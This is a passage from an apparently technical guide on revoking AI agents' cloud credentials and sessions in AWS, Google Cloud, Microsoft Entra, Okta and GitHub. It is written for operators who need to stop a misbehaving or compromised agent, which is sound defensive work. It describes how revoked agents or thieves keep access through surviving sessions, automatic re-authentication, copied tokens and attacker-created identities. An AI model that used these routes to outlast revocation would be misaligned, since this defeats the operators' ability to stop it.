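With a validity of 60 seconds, a heartbeat every 10 seconds and clocks that differ by at most 2 seconds, access would end within 72 seconds. In Deochake's tests with agents based on a small OpenAI model, no tool call succeeded after revocation, and the mechanism made tool calls take 0.71% longer. A kill flag that also stopped the heartbeats would end the agent's access. But every service has to check the proofs, and AWS does not check them for an ordinary access key.

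The more copies of a credential exist, the more likely misuse is and the harder it is to trace. An operator can't count the copies an outsider has made, but can make them less useful by restricting connections to known network addresses, as Cloudflare recommends for connections between companies. This rule would have blocked the 14:00 request, which came from an unfamiliar machine, but not a request from another program on the agent's own server.

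Monitoring determines how long misuse goes on. In the LiteLLM case, an outside researcher reported the malicious release 26 minutes after it appeared, and the public software index quarantined it 77 minutes later. By then, the attacker had been able to access the company's repositories for eleven days. Many people examine public releases of popular software, but only LiteLLM could have noticed a stranger using the master key to its agent platform.

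A stolen key's permissions determine what a thief can do while the key still works. Even a key that only buys computing services can cost its owner a lot of money. *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a loss caused by one stolen key at METR, an organization that tests the abilities of AI models. A thief with a key to the invoice agent's account could take the company's money and its suppliers' bank details.

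The most dangerous permission is the right to create new identities, because it lets a thief keep access after the original key is gone. Datadog Security Labs studied a leaked long-term AWS key that belonged to a user in an organization's management account, which controls all its other accounts. Within 150 minutes, Datadog saw five network addresses try to use the key, though one attacker may have used several of them. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found this single case while looking for attacks, so the case does not show how quickly thieves usually exploit a leaked key.

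Attackers with a powerful leaked key created several new users and gave them administrator rights. They also obtained temporary credentials, which can outlast the key that produced them, and weakened the login requirements for a separate sign-in system. Someone later logged in to that system as one of the new users with only a password. The attackers also set up a small program inside the victim's cloud that could create more users on request from outside, even after the victim revoked the leaked key.

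## Revoking an agent's access in Amazon Web Services

An administrator can cut off an agent in AWS by deactivating its access key, deleting the key, denying its identity all permissions, or deleting the identity. Deactivating the invoice agent's key at 10:05 does not end the session that began at 09:00, so the operator has to handle that session separately.

AWS manages identities through Identity and Access Management (IAM). An IAM user is a permanent account that can have access keys. A role is an identity without keys of its own. Other identities and programs can assume a role by asking AWS for a session with its permissions, and the role's trust policy lists who may do so. The invoice agent is an IAM user because it has an access key. AWS recommends roles for programs because a role has no long-lived key that could leak.

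### Four operations and what they leave alive

Deactivating an access key is reversible, but deleting it is permanent, according to AWS's *How an IAM administrator can manage IAM user access keys*. Will Kruse, who wrote *What to Do If You Inadvertently Expose an AWS Access Key* as a security engineer at AWS, advises deactivating a key before deleting it so that an administrator can restore it if a forgotten program still needs it. AWS last updated the post in 2014, but most of its advice still matches the current documentation.

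Each IAM user can have two access keys, so an operator who deactivates one may leave another active. The user may also have other kinds of credentials. AWS's *Remove or deactivate an IAM user* lists what an administrator must delete before removing a user from the command line, including the password, access keys, signing certificates, SSH keys and credentials for individual services. The list is also a useful inventory of ways to authenticate as the agent.

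The table shows how each operation affects an agent that runs as an IAM user. "Own sessions" are those the user requested for itself, like the invoice agent's 09:00 session, not those it received by assuming a role.

| Operation | What stops | What stays alive | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deactivate the key | Requests signed with that key | Sessions obtained with it, the user's other credentials, and the user's permissions | Yes |
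| Delete the key | The same requests | The same credentials and permissions | No |
| Deny the user all permissions | Actions attempted with any of the user's keys or own sessions | The key, which works again if someone removes the policy, and sessions of roles that the user has assumed | Yes |
| Delete the user | The user's keys, password and own sessions | Sessions of roles that the user has assumed, and any identities it created | No |

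An agent that runs under a role has no access key to deactivate, so the only ways to revoke its access are to deny permissions or delete the identity. Either action affects every session of that role.

AWS uses "deactivate" for two different actions, which can cause confusion. Deactivating a *key* changes the key's status, while deactivating a *user* means attaching a deny policy and leaving the keys as they are. One of AWS's sample policies for deactivating a user applies only between two dates, which suits an employee on leave. If an operator used this policy to stop a misbehaving agent, the agent would regain access on the end date even if no one had decided it was safe.

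### Why a session survives its key

A session has its own secret and expiry time. Kruse warns that replacing an IAM user's key does not invalidate temporary credentials that someone obtained with the old key. Deactivating or deleting the key alone does not invalidate them either. A user's own session can last up to 36 hours. Role sessions last one hour by default, and administrators can extend this to 12 hours.

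An administrator can't make a session's temporary credentials expire early, but can make them useless with a deny policy, because AWS evaluates the session's permissions at every request. AWS's documentation describes this mechanism in two ways that seem contradictory. *Permissions for temporary security credentials* says the credentials stay valid until they expire and nobody can revoke them. *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* says customers can revoke them, but must also change the permissions of the user or role.

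For a user's own sessions, Kruse gives three remedies:

1. Delete the user, after which authentication with its temporary credentials fails.
2. Deny every request made with credentials that AWS issued before a chosen time.
3. Deny the user everything for 36 hours, the longest that temporary credentials can last.

The 36-hour remedy works only if the administrator deactivates the invoice agent's old access key before lifting the policy. By then, every session that existed at the start has expired, but access keys have no expiry date. If the key is still active, whoever holds it can use it again once the policy is lifted.

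Kruse treated role sessions as a smaller concern because they lasted at most an hour at the time. The limit is now 12 hours, so they deserve the same attention as a user's own sessions.

### The two deny policies

A deny-all policy has one statement, which denies every action on every resource, using an asterisk for each. The statement has no condition, so it applies to both long-lived keys and temporary credentials, including sessions that began before the administrator attached the policy. AWS offers a ready-made version called AWSDenyAll for users, groups and roles. Policy changes may take a few minutes to apply.

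To revoke only older sessions, the administrator adds a condition on the time of issue:

```
"Effect": "Deny",
"Action": "*",
"Resource": "*",
"Condition": {
  "DateLessThan": { "aws:TokenIssueTime": "2026-11-20T10:05:00Z" }
}
```

`aws:TokenIssueTime` records when AWS created the temporary credentials. This statement makes AWS refuse requests from any session that began before 10:05 and does not affect later sessions. The value exists only in requests signed with temporary credentials, so the statement has no effect on requests signed directly with an access key, according to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*.

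If the operator only attached this statement to the invoice agent's user, the 09:00 session would stop working, but the access key would still work, and the runtime could use it to obtain another session at 10:06. Deactivating the key prevents this. After taking both steps, the company can still issue a new key and put the agent back to work under the same user, because sessions obtained with the new key have a later time of issue. A deny-all policy would block the new key too.

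For roles, the IAM console has a button that attaches the time-based statement in a policy named AWSRevokeOlderSessions. The policy's cut-off is set about 30 seconds in the future, so it also covers sessions that someone obtains or renews just after an administrator presses the button, before the policy has taken effect everywhere. Pressing the button again updates the cut-off.

### Why the agent can return with a new session

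Revoking a role's older sessions does not change its trust policy, so any identity that could assume the role before can assume it again. The deny policy does not block the new session because AWS issued it after the cut-off time.

AWS says the button is meant to force users to authenticate again. This works well against a thief who has copied a session but can't log in to get another. A workload, however, authenticates without human help. When a program runs on an AWS server with a role attached, AWS gives it temporary credentials and renews them automatically, so an agent set up this way could be working again within about a minute of the revocation.

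An agent can also regain access after a delay, because AWS's command-line tool keeps using a stored session until it expires, even if an administrator has revoked it. An agent that relies on this tool may fail for hours, then recover when the tool requests a new session. An operator watching those failures could easily conclude that the agent had permanently lost access.

To keep the agent out, the administrator has to either deny the role all permissions or both stop the agent from assuming the role and revoke its existing sessions. Changing only the trust policy would leave those sessions working until they expired.

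### The cost of a shared role

Suppose the invoice agent, the nightly reporting script and a second agent all use one role. A deny-all policy on the role stops all three. Revoking the older sessions also interrupts all three, and AWS warns that people using the role may lose unsaved work. The reporting script can recover by requesting a new session, but so can the invoice agent, which makes revoking sessions a weak way to stop the agent.

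AWS therefore also describes how to deny a single session, using a condition that picks it out. The condition can use one of two values:

- `aws:userid` combines the role's unique ID with a name for the session. A policy that denies one such combination leaves the role's other sessions alone.
- `aws:SourceIdentity` is a label that the caller can set when assuming the role, such as the email address of the person behind the request. Nobody can change it afterwards.

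A deny based on the session's name is quick and precise, but the program that assumes the role chooses that name. If the invoice agent's runtime uses a new name each time it starts, the deny stops only the current session. If it always uses `invoice-agent`, the deny also covers later sessions, as long as nobody changes the runtime's code. The source identity is more reliable because it stays fixed throughout the session, but it helps only if the company had configured the agent to set one before the incident.

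AWS offers a third value, `aws:PrincipalArn`, for denying a particular user, role or federated session (one that a user creates for someone who logs in elsewhere). It can't block just one of several workloads that share a role, because a denial that names the role applies to all of its sessions.

Giving each agent its own role makes this choice unnecessary. The operator can deny the whole role without working out which session belongs to which program and without stopping other workloads. Maintaining more roles takes extra work, but operators do that work before an incident rather than during one.

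### Access that a deny policy on the agent can miss

**Permissions in a resource's own policy.** A storage bucket in AWS can have its own policy stating who may read it. If the policy on the company's invoice bucket names the invoice agent, the agent may still be able to read the invoices after an administrator removes every permission from its identity. A deny-all policy attached to that identity blocks this access. AWS states that access through a resource's policy continues "except when those actions are explicitly denied in the identity-based policy".

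The same AWS guide also tells administrators to add an explicit deny to the resource. This backs up the deny-all policy, protecting the invoices if someone later removes that policy from the agent's identity. A deny on the resource is also the natural choice when the company wants to protect one bucket without stopping the agent.

A program can use a session of one role to assume another, which AWS calls role chaining. The new session has the second role's permissions, so denying everything to the first role does not stop it. If the invoice agent works under one role and assumes a second to make foreign payments, the operator has to act on both roles. A deny aimed at the session's name may also fail at the second role, because the program can choose a new name when it assumes that role. The source identity carries over from one role to the next, so it is better than the session name for following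 an agent through a chain.

Many companies let employees log in to AWS through IAM Identity Center, which creates roles from templates called permission sets. Administrators can't edit these roles in IAM, so the procedures above don't work on them. A coding agent on a developer's laptop may use one of these roles through the developer's own login.

Ending the developer's login does not stop such an agent. AWS's *View and end active sessions for your workforce users* warns that ending an Identity Center session leaves active role sessions running. AWS's *Revoke active IAM role sessions created by permission sets* describes how to revoke them using a deny-all statement that the company has already placed in a service control policy, a rule that an organization's central account imposes on its other accounts. The statement targets no particular person until an administrator adds the user's identifier,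 a step that AWS's *Use a Deny policy to revoke active user permissions* explains. A company that has not prepared this policy has to write it during the incident.

Every AWS account has a root user with full control over it. Administrators cannot change the permissions of the root user or of temporary credentials created while signed in as root, so AWS recommends never creating such credentials. An agent should not have a root key, but a study of leaked AWS keys found in 2026 that root keys do end up in programs and public files.

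AWS also excludes service-linked roles, which its own services use to act in a customer's account, from session revocation.

### AWS's quarantine of exposed keys

When AWS finds a customer's access key in a public place, it restricts the key's user without waiting for the customer. It attaches a policy now called AWSCompromisedKeyQuarantineV3 to that user, opens a support case and notifies the account's owner. The key stays active. AWS explains that the policy protects the account "without entirely disabling the exposed key", so that the customer's systems keep running. AWS leaves it to the customer to delete the key.

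The policy denies a long list of specific actions. The list, which AWS last edited in March 2026, covers launching servers, creating users, roles and access keys, reading or deleting stored files, and calling language models through AWS's main model service. The policy also prevents the user from requesting new sessions like the one the invoice agent obtained at 09:00. AWS designed it mainly to limit fraudulent charges. The user can still perform any action that is not on the list if they already had permission for it.

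Quarantine would block both a stranger and the invoice agent from downloading stored invoices. But it starts only if AWS discovers the leak. If a thief copied the key from a private log, AWS would have no public exposure to detect.

The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* reports cloud economist Corey Quinn's argument that a quarantined user can still assume other roles, run commands on existing servers, and stop or delete the account's audit logs. This is his reading of the policy, not a demonstrated attack. The policy's published text supports him on the roles and the logs, since its list of denied actions includes neither assuming a role nor stopping the logging service.

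Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) measured how often owners disable leaked keys. The company had collected 64,024 AWS keys from code repositories, datasets and other public sources. All of them worked when its scanners first found them, and about one in six belonged to a root user. In August 2026 the company retested the 10,616 keys for which it had complete credentials, and 88% still authenticated.

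Truffle found a version of the quarantine policy on 929 (12%) of the 7,590 users behind the working keys. The real number may be higher, because only 1,157 of the users had permissions that let Truffle read the names of their policies. Of the 929, 112 had the original version, which AWS stopped applying in 2023. The owners of those 112 users had left a key active for about three years after AWS told them it was public.

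Truffle benefits from alarming figures because it sells software for finding and analysing leaked keys. Its sample also leaves out keys that owners disabled before the scanners reached them, so the 88% does not describe leaked keys in general. These problems affect the quarantine result less, because 929 cases are more than enough to show that keys can stay active under the policy.

AWS presents quarantine as a supplement to revocation. Its *How do I securely manage IAM access keys?* tells customers to deactivate a compromised key immediately and to keep the quarantine policy in place until they finish cleaning up. Customers who remove the policy early may lose a reduction in fraudulent charges.

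### API keys for Amazon Bedrock

Agents on AWS often use language models through Amazon Bedrock, which hosts models from several companies. A program can call Bedrock with an ordinary access key or role, but AWS also issues API keys that work only for Bedrock. The program sends such a key with its request instead of computing a signature. An agent may therefore hold one key for its model and another for everything else, and deactivating one leaves the other active.

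Bedrock API keys can be short-term or long-term. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock API keys work*, a short-term key has the permissions of the identity that generated it and lasts up to 12 hours, or until the session used to create it ends, if that is sooner. A long-term key belongs to an IAM user, and AWS recommends it only for trying out Bedrock.

Long-term keys are easy to miss because when a developer creates one in the Bedrock console, AWS creates a new IAM user to own it. An operator who checks only the invoice agent's user will not find a Bedrock key made for the agent this way. Long-term keys can also last practically forever. Trend Micro's instructions for finding them show one that expires in 2125. Since September 2025, AWS has let administrators limit how long new keys last and which types are allowed, so a company can refuse any new key valid for more than 90 days.

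An administrator can deactivate a long-term Bedrock API key, reset it to a new secret value, or delete it. AWS's *Handle compromised long-term and short-term Amazon Bedrock API keys* notes that these actions require ordinary AWS credentials, so someone who has only the Bedrock key cannot reactivate it. Deleting the key leaves the IAM user and its permissions in place, so an administrator has to delete the user separately.

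A short-term key has no status that administrators can change. They also cannot prevent people from generating one, because it uses the credentials of an existing session. Administrators can deny the key's use or apply the time-based statement to the identity whose session produced it.

Bedrock API keys work at two endpoints (network addresses that accept requests), each with its own permission. AWS's *Control permissions for generating and using Amazon Bedrock API keys* instructs administrators to deny both `bedrock:CallWithBearerToken` and `bedrock-mantle:CallWithBearerToken`. The sample policy in AWS's guide to compromised keys denies only the first, so an operator who copies it could leave the agent able to call models through the second endpoint.

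Even a correct policy needs testing, because AWS may not enforce it as written. Sonrai Security's *Cracks in the Bedrock* describes a fault that let long-term keys bypass some service control policies at the newer endpoint. AWS fixed the fault in January 2026.

### Identities and stored tokens in AgentCore

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for building and running agents, gives each agent a workload identity, a record that stays the same when the company redeploys or moves the agent. AWS's *Understanding workload identities* describes it as a stable reference for an agent that may use an IAM role for AWS, OAuth tokens for outside services and API keys for other tools. These credentials are still separate, so an operator has to consider each one.

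AgentCore stores OAuth tokens and API keys in what AWS calls a token vault. According to AWS, each token or key is available only to the combination of agent and user that originally obtained it. If 200 employees have each allowed an agent to read their calendars, the vault may hold 200 sets of tokens for that one agent.

heeki, in *Managing credentials and secrets in agentic applications with AgentCore Identity*, a post on a personal blog, explains how the agent gets to use them. When a company deploys an agent on AgentCore's own runtime, the platform creates the workload identity automatically. The agent combines this identity with the login token of the person using it and receives a workload access token. It exchanges that for an access token to the outside service. The vault is therefore not a credential broker, since the agent itself ends up holding a token that it can use directly.

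AWS's *DeleteWorkloadIdentity* documents the call that removes an agent's workload identity. The administrator supplies the agent's name, and a successful call returns an empty response, with no list of tokens the agent may still hold. Deletion should prevent the agent from starting the exchange again under that identity, but it can't recall an access token the agent has already received.

An administrator can also delete the credential provider, the entry AgentCore uses to get tokens from a particular outside service. The software vendor PolicyLayer's listing for this operation, *identity_delete_oauth2_provider*, warns that it permanently deletes the provider's stored secret and the consents users gave through it. Every agent that uses the provider then fails to get tokens, which is the same drawback as a deny-all policy on a shared role.

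The IAM role that the agent uses to access AWS needs its own deny policy. If the invoice agent ran on AgentCore, denying that role all actions would protect the company's AWS account, but a token for an outside accounting service would keep working until it expired or that service revoked it.

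## Revoking an agent's access in Google Cloud, Microsoft Entra and OAuth services

AWS evaluates its policies at every request, so a deny policy can stop a session that still has hours left. Many services that accept OAuth tokens instead verify each token themselves and accept it until it expires. Services that check with the issuer can refuse a token as soon as someone revokes it. This difference explains much of how revocation works in Google Cloud, Microsoft Entra and Okta.

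### Checking a token locally or with its issuer

An agent that uses OAuth sends its access token with every request. If it also has a refresh token, it sends that only to the issuer. Access tokens often last about an hour, while refresh tokens can last for months. An agent that acts in its own name rather than for a user usually has no refresh token. It proves its identity with a secret or key whenever it needs a new access token, so revoking refresh tokens does not stop it.

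Some access tokens are self-contained. They carry the holder's identity and permissions, an expiry time and the issuer's signature, usually in JSON Web Token (JWT) format. The receiving service verifies the signature with the issuer's public key and reads everything else from the token. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a study by the security consultancy ERNW, explains that the service does not contact the issuer during this check. The service will therefore keep accepting the token after an administrator disables the account behind it.

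Other access tokens are opaque, meaning the receiving service can't read anything from them. It has to send the token to the issuer, which reports whether the token is active and what it permits. In OAuth, this check is called introspection.

Suppose the invoice agent's runtime obtained a one-hour token for an outside accounting service at 09:50, and an administrator revokes it at 10:05. If the accounting service uses introspection, it refuses the agent's next request. If it checks tokens locally, the agent can keep changing the accounts until 10:50.

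Local checks are still common because they are fast and keep working when the issuer is down. Introspection adds a network round trip to each request, and according to ERNW, Microsoft does not offer it in Entra for this reason. A service can avoid some of those trips by reusing an answer for a minute or so, but this delays revocation, just as caching the kill flag does in a runtime.

### OAuth revocation and shared signals

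The OAuth revocation standard, RFC 7009, lets an application ask an issuer to invalidate a token by sending the token to an address called the revocation endpoint. This works well when a user disconnects an application, but is less useful in an emergency because the caller needs a copy of the token. After a theft like that of the Drift tokens, the operator wants to revoke every token an application holds, including those the operator has never seen, and the issuer has to provide a separate tool for that.

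RFC 7009 has another limit, which ERNW considers structural. The revocation call informs only the issuer, so a service that checks tokens locally keeps accepting a revoked access token until it expires. Revoking a refresh token is still worthwhile, since the issuer checks that token at every use. The agent then can't get new access tokens and loses access when its last one expires.

One proposal would have had issuers publish lists of revoked tokens for services to fetch regularly. The draft expired without becoming a standard.

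Shared signals work in the opposite direction, with the issuer notifying services when something changes. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines how one service sends security events to another, and its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events such as the revocation of a session. A service that receives one can refuse a token even if its signature is valid and it hasn't expired. But the two systems must already be connected, and the receiver decides how to respond. If the accounting service has no such connection to the company's identity provider, it won't receive an event at 10:05.

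### Service accounts in Google Cloud

Programs in Google Cloud usually run under a service account, an identity that can have long-lived keys. The runtime uses a key to obtain access tokens, which last up to 60 minutes by default, or up to 12 hours if the company allows it. Google warns that nobody can revoke these tokens individually. The command that revokes a user's tokens does not work on service account tokens, and Google's limits on session length apply only to users.

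An administrator can still make the tokens useless by disabling the account. Google then rejects the account's existing tokens and refuses requests for new ones, according to Google Cloud's *Method* reference for the operation. *All access tokens aren't created equal* (2023) explains that all access tokens Google issues are opaque. Disabling an account has the same effect as revoking tokens at an issuer that every service consults.

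Disabling an account is easy to reverse, but re-enabling it also makes its unexpired tokens work again. Suppose a thief copies a one-hour token that Google issued at 10:00, and the operator disables the account at 10:05. If the operator re-enables it at 10:30, the thief can use the token for another half hour. Google Cloud therefore tells customers to wait at least 60 minutes before re-enabling an account, or longer if they have configured a longer token lifetime. The operator should also replace the key first, as when lifting a deny policy in AWS.

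Disabling or deleting only the key is weaker. Google Cloud's *Disable and enable service account keys* states that disabling a key prevents authentication with it, and that an administrator can reverse this at any time. Deleting the key is permanent but leaves the same gap, since Google Cloud's *Method* reference for key deletion states that it does not revoke short-lived credentials already issued with the key. If the operator deletes the key at 10:05, the 10:00 token keeps working until 11:00. Administrators can see disabled keys in Google's web console, but they need the command-line tool or the API to disable one.

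A third option is a deny policy that names the service account. Google Cloud recommends this for investigating an incident without destroying the account, because the policy also applies to active tokens. Google describes the policy as blocking "sensitive APIs and permissions", so an operator should check that it covers everything the agent could do.

Other identities may hold Google's Service Account Token Creator role, which lets them obtain tokens for the account without its key. They can't get tokens while the account is disabled, but can request them again once it is re-enabled. Google's procedure therefore includes removing the role from anyone who should not have it.

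Deleting the service account also blocks its tokens. According to Google Cloud's *Delete and undelete service accounts*, administrators have 30 days to restore the account, after which even Google's support staff cannot recover it. A restored account keeps its identity and roles. A new account with the same name doesn't get the old one's roles, and the original can't be restored until the new one is deleted. Records of the deleted account's roles can remain in the company's policies for up to 60 days, marked as belonging to a deleted account.

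Disabling or deleting a service account cuts off every workload that uses it, the same problem that shared roles cause in AWS. Google Cloud's *Disable and enable service accounts* recommends disabling the account first to find out whether anything important depends on it. The API reference suggests watching for at least 24 hours before deleting it.

### Google API keys and user logins

A standard Google API key has no identity behind it. Google uses it to determine which project to bill and whose quota to use. Google Cloud's *Manage API keys* explains that Google's permission system therefore has no caller to check. If the invoice agent has a service account for reading files and a standard API key for calling Gemini, Google's language model, neither disabling the service account nor naming it in a deny policy affects the key. Google also offers API keys tied to a service account, so the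 operator needs to know which kind the agent has.

To replace a standard key, an administrator must create a new one with the "Rotate key" button and then delete the previous one. An operator who only rotates the key and updates the agent's configuration may not realize that a thief can still use the old key. Administrators can retrieve a deleted API key for 30 days, according to Google Cloud. The security company Aikido measured delays of up to 23 minutes before a deletion took effect.

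A coding agent on a developer's laptop may instead use the developer's own Google login. This access is easier to revoke because Google runs an OAuth revocation endpoint for user tokens. Sending the endpoint a refresh token revokes that token and all its access tokens, and sending an access token also revokes its refresh token. An administrator who has no copy of either token can remove the application from the user's list of connected apps. Google Cloud warns that an attacker who still controls the laptop may copy the new tokens after the developer logs in again. A misbehaving agent still running on the laptop could do the same.

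Agents outside Google Cloud often use federation, in which Google accepts proof of identity from another provider and issues its own token. To cut off such an agent, the operator has to stop Google from issuing new tokens, block those already issued, which can last an hour, and revoke the original credential at the other provider. If the operator blocks access only at Google, the agent may still be able to use that credential elsewhere.

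### Agent identities and blueprints in Microsoft Entra

Microsoft Entra ID is the identity service for Microsoft 365 and Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. Each customer has its own directory, called a tenant. Programs appear in the tenant as service principals, and Microsoft has added a kind of service principal for AI agents, called an agent identity. Every agent identity comes from a blueprint, a template that can produce many agents of the same type.

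The blueprint holds the credentials. Microsoft states that an agent identity has none of its own and that the blueprint acquires tokens on its behalf. Microsoft's page on blueprints, however, describes each agent as having "its own identity, credentials, and permissions". Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026), an independent test, supports the first description. The tester could add secrets, certificates or federated credentials only to the blueprint. Federated credentials let the blueprint use proof of identity from another provider.

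Suppose the invoice agent and nine others come from one blueprint. Datadog Security Labs points out that the blueprint's credentials authenticate all the identities associated with it, so someone who steals its secret can request tokens for any of the ten agents. Disabling the invoice agent's identity stops new tokens only for that agent, and the thief can still request tokens for the other nine. Microsoft confirms that disabling the blueprint prevents all its agent identities from authenticating.

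What the operator should revoke therefore depends on what went wrong. If the invoice agent is making strange payments and nobody has reason to suspect a leak, disabling its identity stops it and leaves the other nine running. If the secret has leaked, the operator has to disable the blueprint or remove the secret. Removing the secret lets the other agents continue with a new one, but a blueprint can have more than one credential, and the thief may have copied several.

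A company may have less control over an agent it bought. Software vendors can publish blueprints for use in many tenants, and the customer's tenant contains only a local record of the blueprint, called the blueprint principal. The credentials are attached to the vendor's blueprint, so the customer can't replace a leaked secret. The customer can disable the principal, or delete it to remove the blueprint from its tenant.

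Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes the "Disable" buttons for single agents and blueprints. It also describes how to stop every agent identity in a tenant with Conditional Access, Entra's system of rules about when to issue a token. One rule blocks tokens for agent identities, another blocks them for the user accounts that some agents have, and a third prevents people from signing in to agents.

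Under Microsoft's instructions, each rule starts in report-only mode, which records what the rule would have blocked but blocks nothing. An operator then has to switch on enforcement. A rule covering "all agent identities" also misses some agents built with earlier versions of Microsoft's tools, because they have ordinary service principals instead of agent identities.

A company can also let people outside the IT department stop an agent. Each agent can have a sponsor, a person responsible for it who has few technical permissions. According to a September 2026 change to Microsoft's documentation, summarized in Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), sponsors can disable or delete agent identities but not enable or restore them. This makes sense for an emergency, because a sponsor who notices a problem can stop the agent at once, and someone with more authority can decide whether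 to restore its access.

### Tokens that Entra has already issued

Entra's "Disable" button stops an agent from authenticating and receiving new tokens. An access token that the invoice agent already has may keep working, because Entra's access tokens are self-contained. Microsoft gives each token a random default lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes. Conditional Access rules may also leave an existing token working, because Entra evaluates them when it issues or refreshes a token.

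Microsoft tried to narrow the gap by shortening token lifetimes but found that this made its services less reliable. It now relies on continuous access evaluation (CAE), which is based on CAEP. Entra notifies participating services of certain events, such as an administrator disabling a user, and those services then refuse the user's tokens. Microsoft aims to respond in near real time but allows for delays of up to 15 minutes.

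For programs, CAE covers much less. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it applies only to requests sent to Microsoft Graph, the interface to data such as email, files and directory entries. It responds when someone disables or deletes the service principal, or when Microsoft's risk detection rates the service principal as high risk. The page lists service principals for a company's own business applications as supported but does not mention agent identities, so a company should test whether CAE covers its agents.

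To measure coverage of Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) for users, ERNW requested tokens for hundreds of Microsoft services and checked each for the marker that shows CAE support. Of the 740 tokens it could read, 33 had the marker. ERNW found no sign of support in Azure Resource Manager, which creates and deletes cloud resources, in Azure Storage, or in Key Vault, which stores secrets. An agent with access to those services could do serious damage during the hour or so that its token remains valid.

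CAE applies to a token only if the request declares that the program can handle a sudden refusal. Otherwise, Entra issues an ordinary token. ERNW found that Microsoft's own programs often request ordinary tokens even for services that support CAE, and warns that a thief with a stolen refresh token can do this deliberately. The same reasoning applies to a thief with a blueprint's secret.

Microsoft lets CAE tokens last up to 28 hours because it expects to revoke them when needed. After an event that CAE doesn't cover, such a token can therefore keep working longer than an ordinary one. Only 7 of the 33 services in ERNW's sample used the longer lifetime, and a Conditional Access setting for sign-in frequency returns it to the usual range.

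ERNW describes an experiment in which Fabian Bader, a security researcher, compared the two kinds of token on Microsoft Graph. Deleting or disabling a user sometimes also invalidated ordinary tokens before they expired. He ran only one series of measurements, on user accounts, so an operator should not count on the same result for an agent.

Since August 2026, administrators have had clear guidance on using CAE against a suspicious application. Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) reports a Microsoft post that recommends marking the service principal as compromised with the command `Confirm-MgRiskyServicePrincipalCompromised`. If the application's tokens support CAE, Entra then revokes its access and the application has to authenticate again. An application with a valid secret can do so within seconds, as an AWS workload can after someone revokes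 its older sessions, so the operator also needs a Conditional Access rule that blocks risky service principals. Microsoft requires a premium licence to create such a rule for ordinary service principals, and the rule does not cover applications from outside vendors.

### Managed identities

Many programs on Azure use a managed identity, a service principal whose credentials Microsoft creates and renews. The program requests tokens from the platform it runs on, so it never stores a secret that could leak. But managed identities also give an operator fewer ways to stop an agent. Continuous access evaluation (CAE) does not support them, Conditional Access does not cover them, and customers cannot configure how long the tokens last.

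Deleting a managed identity is a poor way to pause an agent. Replying to He (2025) in *How to disable soft deletion for entra resource in tenant*, a moderator from Microsoft's external staff explains that the deleted identity remains visible for 30 days but customers cannot restore it. Removing the identity's Azure role assignments is easier to reverse. Azure looks up those roles when a request arrives, so removing them can also block requests that use a still-valid token. The operator should save a list of the roles first so that someone can reassign them later.

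An agent can have both kinds of identity, because Microsoft lets a blueprint use a managed identity as its federated credential. In that case, disabling the blueprint leaves the managed identity active, with any permissions of its own.

### Deleting and restoring agents in Entra

Deleting a blueprint eventually deletes all the agents created from it. Entra first moves the blueprint to a recycle bin, and a background task later moves its agent identities and their user accounts there too. Microsoft warns that hours or days can pass before that task runs.

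The delay hardly matters for a planned retirement, but in an emergency the operator should disable the blueprint before deleting it, because Microsoft explicitly says that disabling it stops the agents from authenticating. Deletion also takes longer because administrators can't do it in Entra's web console. Microsoft directs them to its programming interface or PowerShell, a command-line tool.

Administrators have 30 days to restore what they deleted. If they restore the blueprint principal before the background task runs, the agents are unaffected. Once the task has run, they must also restore each agent separately. Microsoft's interface can't filter the recycle bin for agent identities, so a company with 200 agents on one blueprint should keep its own list of their IDs.

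An administrator can permanently delete an agent identity before the 30 days end, for example to make room for new agents. This completes de-provisioning within Entra but does not remove the agent from outside services.

### Storage keys and signed links

Some credentials for Azure Storage do not depend on any Entra identity. Each storage account has two account keys, and either one gives full access to its data. If the invoice agent's configuration contains an account key, disabling the agent in Entra leaves that key working, because requests made with it do not name an Entra identity.

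A program with an account key can also create signed links, which Azure calls shared access signatures. Each link allows its holder to do specific things, such as read one folder, until a set time. The program can create one without contacting Azure, so Azure has no list of the links that exist. An agent might email a supplier an invoice link that works for a year.

An administrator can revoke such a link by regenerating the account key that signed it, but this also breaks every other link and program that relies on that key. If the company tied the link to a stored access policy when creating it, the administrator can instead delete the policy without breaking other links. Azure also offers links signed using an Entra login. These last at most seven days, and administrators can revoke them without changing the account keys.

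A company can turn off account keys for a storage account, so that every request needs an Entra identity. Disabling the agent's identity is then much more effective, although tokens already issued keep working until they expire.

### Okta's kill switch for AI agents

Okta for AI Agents lets companies register agents in Okta's identity service and control which tokens they receive. Its "kill switch" consists of three manual steps, in which an administrator disables the agent's record, the linked application, and the authorization server that issues the agent's tokens. Suspicious behavior doesn't trigger any of these steps, though Okta plans to add automatic triggers. Okta advises customers who need a fast response to set up their own alerts and written procedures.

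After all three steps, the agent can't obtain new tokens, but its existing tokens remain valid until they expire or an administrator revokes them separately. Tokens from Okta's built-in authorization server last 60 minutes, and customers can't change that.

Okta's tokens are JWTs, so revoking them separately may not be enough. A service that checks them locally will still accept them, for the reason ERNW gives about Entra. The operator therefore needs to know how each service the agent uses verifies tokens.

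The third step, disabling the authorization server, also stops new tokens for any other applications that use it. This is a good reason to give agents their own server.

### Revoking by credential type at GitHub

Coding agents often use a developer's token to work on GitHub. Until August 2026, GitHub's emergency controls for companies acted on all of a user's credentials at once, so stopping the agent also locked out the developer's other tools. GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* announced that administrators could now limit these controls to one type of credential, such as personal access tokens or SSH keys. They can apply the controls to a single user or the whole organization.

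GitHub offers two actions, revocation and deauthorization. Revocation deletes the credential or makes it invalid. Deauthorization only withdraws its approval to reach the company's resources through single sign-on, and the credential still exists. If the developer's token also gives access to personal projects, a thief could still use it on those projects after deauthorization.

Revoking credentials by type is more precise than before, but may still be too broad to stop only one agent. If a developer has one personal access token for the agent and another for a backup script, deleting all tokens of that type stops both. A company can avoid this by giving the agent its own account.

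### What each operation stops

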